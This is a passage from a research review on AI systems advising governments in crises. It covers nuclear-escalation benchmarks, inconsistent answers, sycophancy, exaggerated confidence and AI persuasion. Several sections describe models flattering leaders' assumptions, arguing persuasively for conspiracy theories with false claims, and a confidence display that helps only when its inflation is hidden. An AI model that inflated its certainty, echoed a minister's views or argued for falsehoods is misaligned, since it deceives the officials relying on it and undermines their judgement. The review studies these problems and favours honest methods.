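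CSIS researchers and the company Scale AI have since tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country that the model advised and asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers.

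Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31% when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. This seems to reverse the earlier pattern, but the two benchmarks tested different models, and the first measured escalation in general while the second measured only nuclear options. A ministry therefore can't assume that a bias found in one model, or with one kind of question, will appear in another.

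The differences between countries are not necessarily errors. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a model might reasonably give Pakistan and the United States different advice. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the models' advice with, and experts can disagree sharply about such cases.

### The same question asked again

In 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues found that language models could change their decisions in a military crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or reran the same one. Newer models are also inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

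An official who asks an AI system only once would not see that its answers vary. If the system recommends a nuclear threat in two answers out of five, the official has a 40% chance of receiving that recommendation and may assume the system gives it consistently. Asking several times would reveal the variation with little effort. Split answers might mean that the options are almost equally good, or that the system has no sound basis for choosing. Either way, the official has less reason to defer to any single answer.

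A model's consistency doesn't show that its recommendations are good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving the same answer all five times for 72% of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues didn't test the consistency of human experts, who might also give different advice on different days.

Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. In a further test, the prompts also specified which language to reason in. With English prompts, the model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

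Five of the nine models recommended a nuclear launch in most runs in every language. The prompt encouraged this by describing the task as a game, telling the advisor to win and guaranteeing that a launch would bring victory, so the experiment doesn't show that these models would recommend a real nuclear strike. But it shows that two ministries could give the same model the same facts and get opposite recommendations because they work in different languages.

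Multiple-choice questions can also make models look more rigid than they are. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of answers on other topics. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Conditional offers are a normal part of diplomacy, so a test that leaves them out may miss some of a model's best advice.

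### Why better advice is hard to define

Advice on foreign policy can't be tested the way an algorithm's medical advice often can, partly because officials can accept the same forecast and still want different things. If an algorithm flags a possible tumour, a biopsy can show whether it was right, and the doctor and patient usually agree that finding a tumour early is good.

Suppose evacuating the embassy has a cost C, such as damage to an alliance, whether or not the city falls. Staying has a cost L if the city falls and no cost if it doesn't. With a probability p that the city will fall, evacuation is better when

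p × L > C, or p > C / L.

One minister thinks being caught in the city would be ten times as bad as leaving unnecessarily, and so should leave if p is above 10%. Another cares much more about the alliance and thinks being caught would be only 1.25 times as bad, and so should leave only if p is above 80%. If the system's forecast of 70% is right, the first minister should leave and the second should stay. If the system recommends leaving without information about C and L, it favors the first minister's values over the second's, even if its forecast is perfect.

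Crisis advice is also hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice. For example, the course of the war alone can't answer the question in the title of the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* Answering it also requires an estimate of what would have happened if the United States had not attacked. If Claude has since learned how the war went, asking it now would not recreate the advice it would have given beforehand.

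The gravest decisions have few precedents. Payne points out that we have only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, and that no crisis between great powers has led to their use. That record may be partly luck, so human restraint may look more reliable than it is. With so little history, we can't judge a model's nuclear recommendations by comparing what happened when leaders followed similar advice with what happened when they rejected it.

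Leaders may also have information that the system lacks, such as a private promise from a rebel commander or a concession they are secretly willing to make. This can be a good reason to reject a recommendation, but it is also a convenient excuse, since a minister can always claim to know more. One test is to give the missing information to a system cleared to receive it and see whether the advice changes. If a rebel promise not to attack a city only lowers the forecast probability of an attack from 70% to 65%, the promise does not justify treating the city as safe.

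### Advice that agrees with the leader

Giving a system more information about the minister's thinking is also risky because language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

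Sycophancy removes much of the benefit of asking for advice. In the earlier coup example, the official's initial estimate was 20% and the advisor's was 60%. If the two were equally accurate and made independent errors, the official should have moved to 40%. A sycophantic system that had been given the official's estimate might answer 40%, and the official would then move only to 30%. The official might also become more confident, because an apparently independent estimate was fairly close to their own.

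Researchers have measured agreeable behaviour in language models, but mostly among ordinary users. In Maier and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, the model affirmed participants' plans much more often than human advisors did. Some of those plans may have deserved approval, so the gap doesn't measure sycophancy alone. In the South Korean dispute, both sides published Gemini answers that supported them. This may also reflect sycophancy, but the two sides may have asked about different issues.

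Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to a leader's situation. They added sentences to some scenarios saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but the other five models showed no significant change. A minister who mentions a favoured option might influence some systems similarly. However, a threat to the state's survival is a new fact that could justify a stronger response, so the increase may not be sycophancy.

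A cleaner test would keep the facts the same and change only the minister's stated preference. If a system recommended sanctions in 70% of scenarios when the minister favoured them and 40% when the minister opposed them, the stated preference would have shifted the rate by 30 percentage points. A ministry could run this test before adopting a system. Officials could also ask the system for its forecast before revealing their own.

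### Questions that justify high confidence

An AI system has the best grounds for confidence in a forecast when the question will be resolved soon, has a clear answer and resembles many earlier questions on which the system has a good record. Whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by the end of March often meets these conditions. A system can have good reason to be confident in a probability near 50%, not only in one near 0% or 100%.

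Predicting an opponent is harder in a severe crisis, even for a system that predicts well in calmer times. Payne's models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but some failed badly as deadlines approached. In two games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats, and just afterwards GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. A minister should therefore be wary of a forecast that relies mainly on how a rival behaved when it had less to lose.

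An AI system should usually be even less confident about what a policy will achieve. To claim that sanctions will make a withdrawal more likely, it needs one forecast with sanctions and another without them, and events can test only one. It can be confident in a recommendation only if the recommendation is conditional, such as "leave if you would not accept a 10% chance of being caught in the city". The system can check the arithmetic, but the minister has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

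A track record usually can't provide enough evidence to justify near-certainty. In 100 forecasts at 99%, a well-calibrated system would be wrong about once, while a system that should have said 95% would be wrong about five times. No ministry will see 100 similar sieges, so it can't tell from past results which kind of system it has. A 99% forecast that a besieged capital will fall therefore needs direct evidence, such as confirmed reports that the garrison has surrendered.

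## How the confidence an advisor states changes decisions

An official who hears an AI system honestly report that a besieged city has a 70% chance of falling may still give that figure too little weight. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people gave more accurate final answers when advice looked more certain than it was. This is awkward for honest advisors, because it suggests that modest exaggeration could benefit the people they advise.

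### When exaggeration made people more accurate

Each participant answered 32 two-option questions on one of four tasks: choosing the period of a painting (Art), naming the US city in a photograph (Cities), deciding whether an online comment was sarcastic (Sarcasm), or judging from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (Census). They moved a pointer along a scale to show which option they favoured and how strongly. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again.

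Vodrahalli and colleagues used the answers of 246 people to build a model of how people respond to advice. It has two stages:

1. Activation: the person either changes their response or ignores the advice. Participants changed their response in about half of cases, from 35% on Sarcasm to 56% on Cities.
2. Integration: a person who does respond decides how far to move. Participants moved furthest when confident advice contradicted their first answer.

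In the first stage, stated confidence can determine whether advice has any effect. Suppose an official is 65% sure that a city will hold, and listens only to advisors who are at least 10 percentage points more certain than that. The official would ignore a 70% forecast that the city will fall but follow a 76% forecast. If the system's 70% claims are right more often than the official's 65% claims, exaggerating the forecast to 76% improves the official's choice.

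To choose how much to exaggerate, the researchers worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the advice favoured an option with confidence p, participants saw

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)), where A = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With α = 1 and β = 0, participants see the original confidence figure. A higher α exaggerates confident advice more than hesitant advice, while a higher β adds the same amount to the log-odds of all advice. For example, advice given with 70% confidence has log-odds of 0.85. Adding 1 gives 1.85, which participants see as 86%. Advice given with barely more than 50% confidence appears as 73%. The function never changes which option the advice favours.

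The researchers chose the α and β that their model predicted would lead to the best final answers. The chosen β was large, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident. They then recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. They later repeated the Art and Cities tasks with 50 British participants each.

| Task | People before advice | Advice alone | People after original advice | Extra gain from exaggeration |
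|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | Larger (8.5 points in Britain) |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | Larger (1.7 points in Britain) |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | Smaller or none |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | Smaller or none |

The accuracy figures for people come from the group whose answers the researchers used to build the model. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant across the US and British trials combined (p = 0.009).

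The table also suggests why exaggeration worked. Someone who copied all the advice on Art would have scored 90%, but people reached only 75.5%, so anything that made them follow the advice more often was likely to help. In a follow-up with 100 people on the Art task, showing the same high confidence for every answer helped about as much as the tailored exaggeration, even though it gave people no way to tell which advice was more certain. People therefore seem to have gained by following good advice more often, rather than by getting better at recognising it. This is tentative, because each group had only about 25 people.

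Part of the benefit may have come from correcting an understatement. The researchers told all participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but the advice was right about 90% of the time on Art and 87% on Cities, the two tasks with the largest gains.

### What exaggeration costs

If a system has 70% confidence in each of 100 views but displays 86%, the user expects about 14 failures and sees 30. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they never discovered this discrepancy. An official who recorded the outcomes would need about 33 such forecasts, on average, before the evidence favoured a true rate of 70% over 86% by 20 to 1.

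The accuracy scores also miss some of the harm done by inflated confidence, because they depend only on which of the two options a person finally favours. Many decisions have a threshold other than 50%. In the embassy case, the minister should evacuate only if the chance of the city falling is above 80%, so they would be right to stay after an honest forecast of 70%. A display of 86% would lead them to evacuate needlessly, even though both figures correctly indicate that the city is more likely to fall than to hold.

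The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, and it was more accurate than individual participants on every task. The researchers didn't test experts or study how people's trust changes over time. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not currently suitable for practical use.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that advice was less useful when an AI overstated its confidence. Their 126 participants decided which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In a second experiment, another 126 people learned during practice whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and received feedback on their answers.

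| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, first experiment | Accuracy gain, first experiment | Accuracy gain, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI in the first experiment realised that it was overconfident, compared with 74% in the second. Those in the second experiment followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more right advice, so their accuracy hardly improved. They lost trust in the AI's answers, which were exactly as accurate as before, when they could have treated its stated confidence of 80% as 70%.

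The two studies most likely disagree because the AI's lead over the people it advised differed in size. On Art, the advice was 26 percentage points more accurate than the people who received it. Li and colleagues' AI was right 70% of the time and people alone about 65%, so copying every answer would have gained only about 5 points. People with the calibrated AI gained more than twice that, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. Exaggerated confidence made those mistakes harder to reject. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the predicted benefit also shrank with less accurate advice, from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points at 75%. A ministry rarely knows how much more accurate its system is than its officials, so it usually couldn't tell whether exaggeration would help or harm them.

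Trust may also suffer once people see the results. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants judged 60 answers from a simulated AI, bet up to 10 cents on each judgement, and got feedback every time. One group saw only answers whose stated confidence was a good guide to whether they were right. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers stated with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten.

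The group that saw the confident errors bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the other group. It also became worse at judging when the AI was right (78% against 89%) and earned less per question after the errors (4.0 cents against 5.2 cents). In a further test, more than 25 questions after five confident errors, the group's average bets were still no higher. Five right answers with very low stated confidence did slightly less damage, and participants later earned 4.2 cents per question.

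These errors were far more extreme than the ones exaggeration would usually produce. A calibrated system with 85% confidence would get all five answers wrong in only about one in 13,000 sets of five, so participants had good reason to suspect a fault. A system that displayed 70% as 86% would disappoint its users more gradually. But a ministry may use the same system for years, so even a slow loss of trust could outweigh the early benefit. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no conflict with the 2022 result, because the 2022 experiments did not follow trust over time.

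### Probability words in intelligence reports

Officials often receive probabilities as words, which gives an advisor another way to appear more or less certain than it is. Sherman Kent helped write a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase took it to mean anything from about 20% to 80%.

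US intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%, with matching terms for low probabilities. On this scale, the exaggeration from 70% to 86% would turn "likely" into "very likely".

Fixed definitions help only if readers apply them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), reports that people interpret "likely", "unlikely" and their "very" forms consistently enough for standard scales. Interpretations of "possible", which the US scale leaves out, vary much more, with some people reading it as close to 0% and others as close to 50%. Petridis and colleagues also cite research by Wintle and colleagues in which people followed official definitions less consistently for negative terms such as "unlikely".

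Readers also interpret words like "unlikely" differently depending on the event. According to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), the same expression suggests a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when the consequences are severe. A minister could therefore read "unlikely" differently in a warning about a nuclear strike than in a warning about a trade dispute.

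Even when readers know exactly what range "likely" covers, the word is less precise than a number. Forecasts of 56% and 79% are both "likely", but a minister who should evacuate above 75% needs to know which. Putting the number next to the word solves this problem.

The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that judgement is. One 70% forecast might rest on satellite images and several independent sources, and another on a single rumour. Both support the same choice if the minister has to decide today, but if the decision can wait, the weaker evidence is a reason to look for more, because the next report could move the forecast to 40% or 90%. Analysts are not supposed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "very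 likely".

An AI advisor could follow the same practice by giving a 70% chance and then explaining separately that the estimate depends on two unconfirmed reports. It could then admit that its evidence is thin without making the forecast vaguer. The experiments on exaggeration did not allow this separation, because they used a single number to convey everything about the advisor's certainty.

### How language models word their doubts

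Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. A minister who reads a model's advice that a coup is "possible" might therefore infer a lower probability than the model assigns to that word.

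The same problem can arise when a model summarises someone else's report. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave an expression of uncertainty a higher probability when it described a statement they would themselves have rated as true. If an agency writes that an attack is "likely", a model whose own estimate of an attack is high might report 80%, while one whose estimate is low might report 60%. Keeping the agency's original wording, or its number if it gave one, would prevent this.

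Models also use such words inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the other answers contradicted it. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

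For GPT-5, this average differed from the model's actual confidence by 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on questions from other sets. An official who had learned what a model's "probably" means in economic forecasts could badly misread the word in a forecast of troop movements. Asking for numbers avoids this problem, but a track record is still needed to show whether the numbers are calibrated.

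*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models sounded overconfident in all five languages it tested, but hedged more in Japanese than in English. People's reliance on confident wording also varied by language, but the risk of overreliance was high in all five.

More hedging doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, without making them more accurate. Other ways of showing uncertainty have problems too. In the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers. Marking the uncertainty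 of each stated relationship led people to check fewer outside sources, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking.

### Why a calibrated number can still mislead

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing participants an AI's confidence made their trust follow it, with a clear increase when it was above 80%. But this did not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* explains that participants struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about. Knowing when to doubt the AI was therefore of little use to them when they had no better answer.

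People also compare the AI's confidence with their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which participants initially disagreed with an AI. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that weighing the AI's confidence against one's own can lead to the wrong decision even when the AI's confidence values are perfectly calibrated.

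Suppose an embassy has received 200 forecasts of attacks, half giving a 40% chance and half giving a 60% chance. Before seeing each forecast, an official recorded whether an attack seemed likely.

| System's forecast | Official thought an attack likely | Official thought an attack unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 attacks in 20 cases (80%) | 24 attacks in 80 cases (30%) |
| 60% | 30 attacks in 50 cases (60%) | 30 attacks in 50 cases (60%) |

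The system is calibrated, because attacks followed 40 of the 100 forecasts at 40% and 60 of the 100 at 60%. The official's judgement is useful too, since attacks were more common when the official expected them. But if evacuation is worthwhile only when the risk is above 70%, the best policy when the official expects an attack is to evacuate if the system's forecast is 40% and to stay if it is 60%.

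This could happen if the official has secret sources in places where the system has little data. But hardly anyone would discover such a policy. An official who evacuates at 40% will naturally also evacuate at 60%, and so will either evacuate too often or miss the most dangerous cases.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore add a condition they call human alignment. If the system's confidence and the person's own confidence each stay the same or rise from one group of cases to another, the event must be at least as frequent in the second group. The example breaks this rule because the frequency drops from 80% to 60% as the system's forecast rises. When the rule holds, an official can make the best decisions while treating a higher forecast as a stronger reason to act.

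One way to satisfy the rule is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the system separately for each level of the official's own confidence. The system would display 80% for the 20 cases in the top left of the table, 30% for the 80 cases beside them, and 60% for the rest. These numbers are calibrated and therefore honest. Unlike exaggeration, this method changes the display by using more information.

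The system has to know how sure the official is before it displays a number. This could make the model sycophantic unless separate software adjusts the forecast after the model has made it. The ministry would also need enough past cases at every combination of confidence levels, which is realistic for routine forecasts but not for sieges.

The evidence for a practical benefit is still limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks. People with advice did better than the AI alone only on the Cities task, where the AI's confidence was closest to satisfying the rule. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that alignment was the cause.

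*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and a perfectly calibrated AI forecast. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Adjusting the AI's numbers for a group with the worst alignment improved results by only about 2 points. The adjustment removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better method might achieve more.

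### Getting honest advice the weight it deserves

An honest advisor can try to change how reliable an official thinks it is, rather than exaggerate a number to change what the official believes about the event. For example, it could show its record at the confidence level it is stating. With a forecast of 70%, it could report that it has made 50 forecasts between 65% and 75%, and 36 of those events happened.

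Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, come closest to testing this. They asked lay people to screen 15 images for skin cancer with an AI that was right about 12 of them. Calibrated confidence percentages gave no significant benefit over uncalibrated ones. When people saw the same calibrated confidence as a frequency among similar cases, they adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less biased towards their first answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect on whether people accepted its advice than its stated confidence did.

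A record could also persuade people for the wrong reasons. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which any statement about an AI's accuracy increased reliance, even one that it was right 50% of the time on a two-option task. The West Point cadets responded similarly to descriptions of testing. The record should therefore come from the ministry's own scoring of the system and its officials. It should also show the uncertainty, since 36 successes in 50 forecasts are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%.

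Openly adjusted numbers may be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and were then tested without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, some saw properly calibrated probabilities, and others saw no probabilities. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. They became less certain overall, but did not learn which images they should be more certain about.

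Here too, accurately stated confidence was not the most helpful display. According to the study, however, this result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. Developers should keep the calibrated probability available and openly label any version they have altered for teaching.

The same openness would probably make exaggeration ineffective in real advice. An official who knows that the system adds 1 to its log-odds can convert 86% back to 70% and is no better off than before. Li and colleagues' participants did worse, because learning that the AI was overconfident made them distrust its answers. Exaggeration therefore seems to work only if the user doesn't know about it, so even an advisor that exaggerated purely for the user's benefit would have to hide how it works.

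An honest advisor can probably offset some under-reliance by stating probabilities as frequencies, presenting its past forecasts fairly, and giving numbers that take account of the official's own confidence. No experiment has directly compared these methods with exaggerating confidence, so they may recover less accuracy than exaggeration would in the short term. They also depend on a record of similar forecasts, which a system advising on whether a capital will fall may not have.

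## How AI arguments and conversations change minds

An AI advisor with no record of forecasting sieges can still give reasons for its forecast. It can tell the minister that the capital has a 70% chance of falling because the rebels have cut the last supply road, and it can respond to the ambassador's doubts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that two language models changed people's political opinions 41% and 52% more in conversation than through a 200-word message. Jones and colleagues found a similar advantage for conversation over static hints in their quiz experiments.

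But good arguments for bad advice can do harm. An advisor can't identify which of its confident views are wrong, so it can't choose to argue hard only when it is right. It needs methods that persuade people more when its advice is right than when it is wrong.

### A test for methods of persuasion

Suppose an advisor recommends one of two options and is right in a share r of cases. A new way of presenting its advice raises people's acceptance of right recommendations by g percentage points and of wrong ones by h. The share of correct decisions then changes by

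r × g − (1 − r) × h.

If g and h are both 10 points, an advisor that is right 80% of the time improves decisions by 6 points, while one that is right 40% of the time makes them 2 points worse. When g and h are equal, the method only increases the advisor's influence. If g is larger than h, the method also helps people tell good advice from bad, which appropriate reliance requires.

A ministry that knows its system is usually right could accept a method that merely amplifies it. For a siege or a coup, nobody knows r very well, so a method for which g is larger than h is much safer.

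### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

An early result suggested that AI arguments could make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The arguments reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

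*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20%.

GPT-4 Turbo always argued for the better-supported side, so the experiment couldn't show whether false arguments would have worked as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured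 belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments against the theory | Change in belief after arguments for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to argue accurately | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the instruction, the model moved people about as far towards falsehoods as towards the truth. People in the first experiment rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. But large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of participants moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

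Instructing the model to argue accurately reduced the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the instruction. The instruction didn't significantly weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

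An accuracy rule therefore passes the test, but most of the protection comes from the model, because the participants were poor at filtering out false claims. A model that follows the rule can still mislead people with true statements. For example, an advisor could accurately report every sign that the capital will fall but leave out the relief column on its way. To avoid this, it would have to hold its overall case to the same standard of accuracy as each fact.

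Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, after the model had argued for conspiracy theories, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. An AI advisor that discovers it has given the minister a false report may therefore be able to undo the damage, at least if it speaks up quickly, since the corrections in the experiment came immediately.

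### Evidence and detail

The largest experiments on AI persuasion help explain why false arguments can work so well. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Giving plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers only told a model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

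The strategy made several models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Training had a similar effect. When the researchers used software to pick whichever of a model's possible replies seemed most persuasive, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

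The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. More likely, making more claims persuades people, and models make more errors when pushed to produce many claims. An honest advisor might therefore lose little persuasiveness by leaving out doubtful claims, provided it has enough good ones.

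*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

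Much of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Participants could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Adding more evidence therefore seems to help wrong advice as much as right advice.

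A minister who heard 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation would get a new one every 23 seconds, which is too fast to check. The slower AI made about a third as many claims but kept about 70% of the persuasive effect. An advisor could give the minister a few decisive facts with their sources, which staff would have time to check, and still be quite persuasive.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter in a long debate about an alliance, but it wouldn't protect a minister who has to decide about the embassy tonight.

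Changing someone's opinion also doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most action. So a minister might accept everything an AI advisor says about the siege and still not order the evacuation.

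### Right and wrong answers with money at stake

Political opinions usually have no correct answer, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions to test how persuasion affects accuracy. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some chatted with another participant who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

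| Share of correct answers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. If we use these as g and h in the formula, an advisor as persuasive as Claude would have to be right on more than 55% of such questions to do more good than harm. If it were right on 80%, it would raise accuracy by about 7 points.

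Among people who would otherwise have disagreed with it, Claude was nearly twice as persuasive when it was right as when it was wrong. Without a persuader, about 70 answers in 100 would have been right and 30 wrong. Claude's true arguments corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, and its false arguments changed about 22% of the right answers to wrong ones. Part of this advantage may reflect that people who were wrong were less sure of themselves. Claude's arguments appear to fail the test because h is larger than g, but h is larger because most people already knew the right answer, which gave Claude more chances to mislead than to correct.

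Researchers disagree about why language models are so persuasive. Liu and colleagues link Claude's success to words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". But in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer such words than human persuaders, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. The quiz conversations were much shorter, so confident language may have mattered more there than in a long discussion full of evidence.

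### Tailoring, emotion and repetition

Using personal information to tailor arguments, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added only 0.43 points to the AI's effect in the 2025 experiments. The methods ranged from telling the model about the person's initial view to training it on data about age, gender and politics. A model that answers someone's objections is already adapting to that person, which may be why extra facts added so little. An advisor that has studied a minister for years could know far more than these models did, so tailoring might have a larger effect there.

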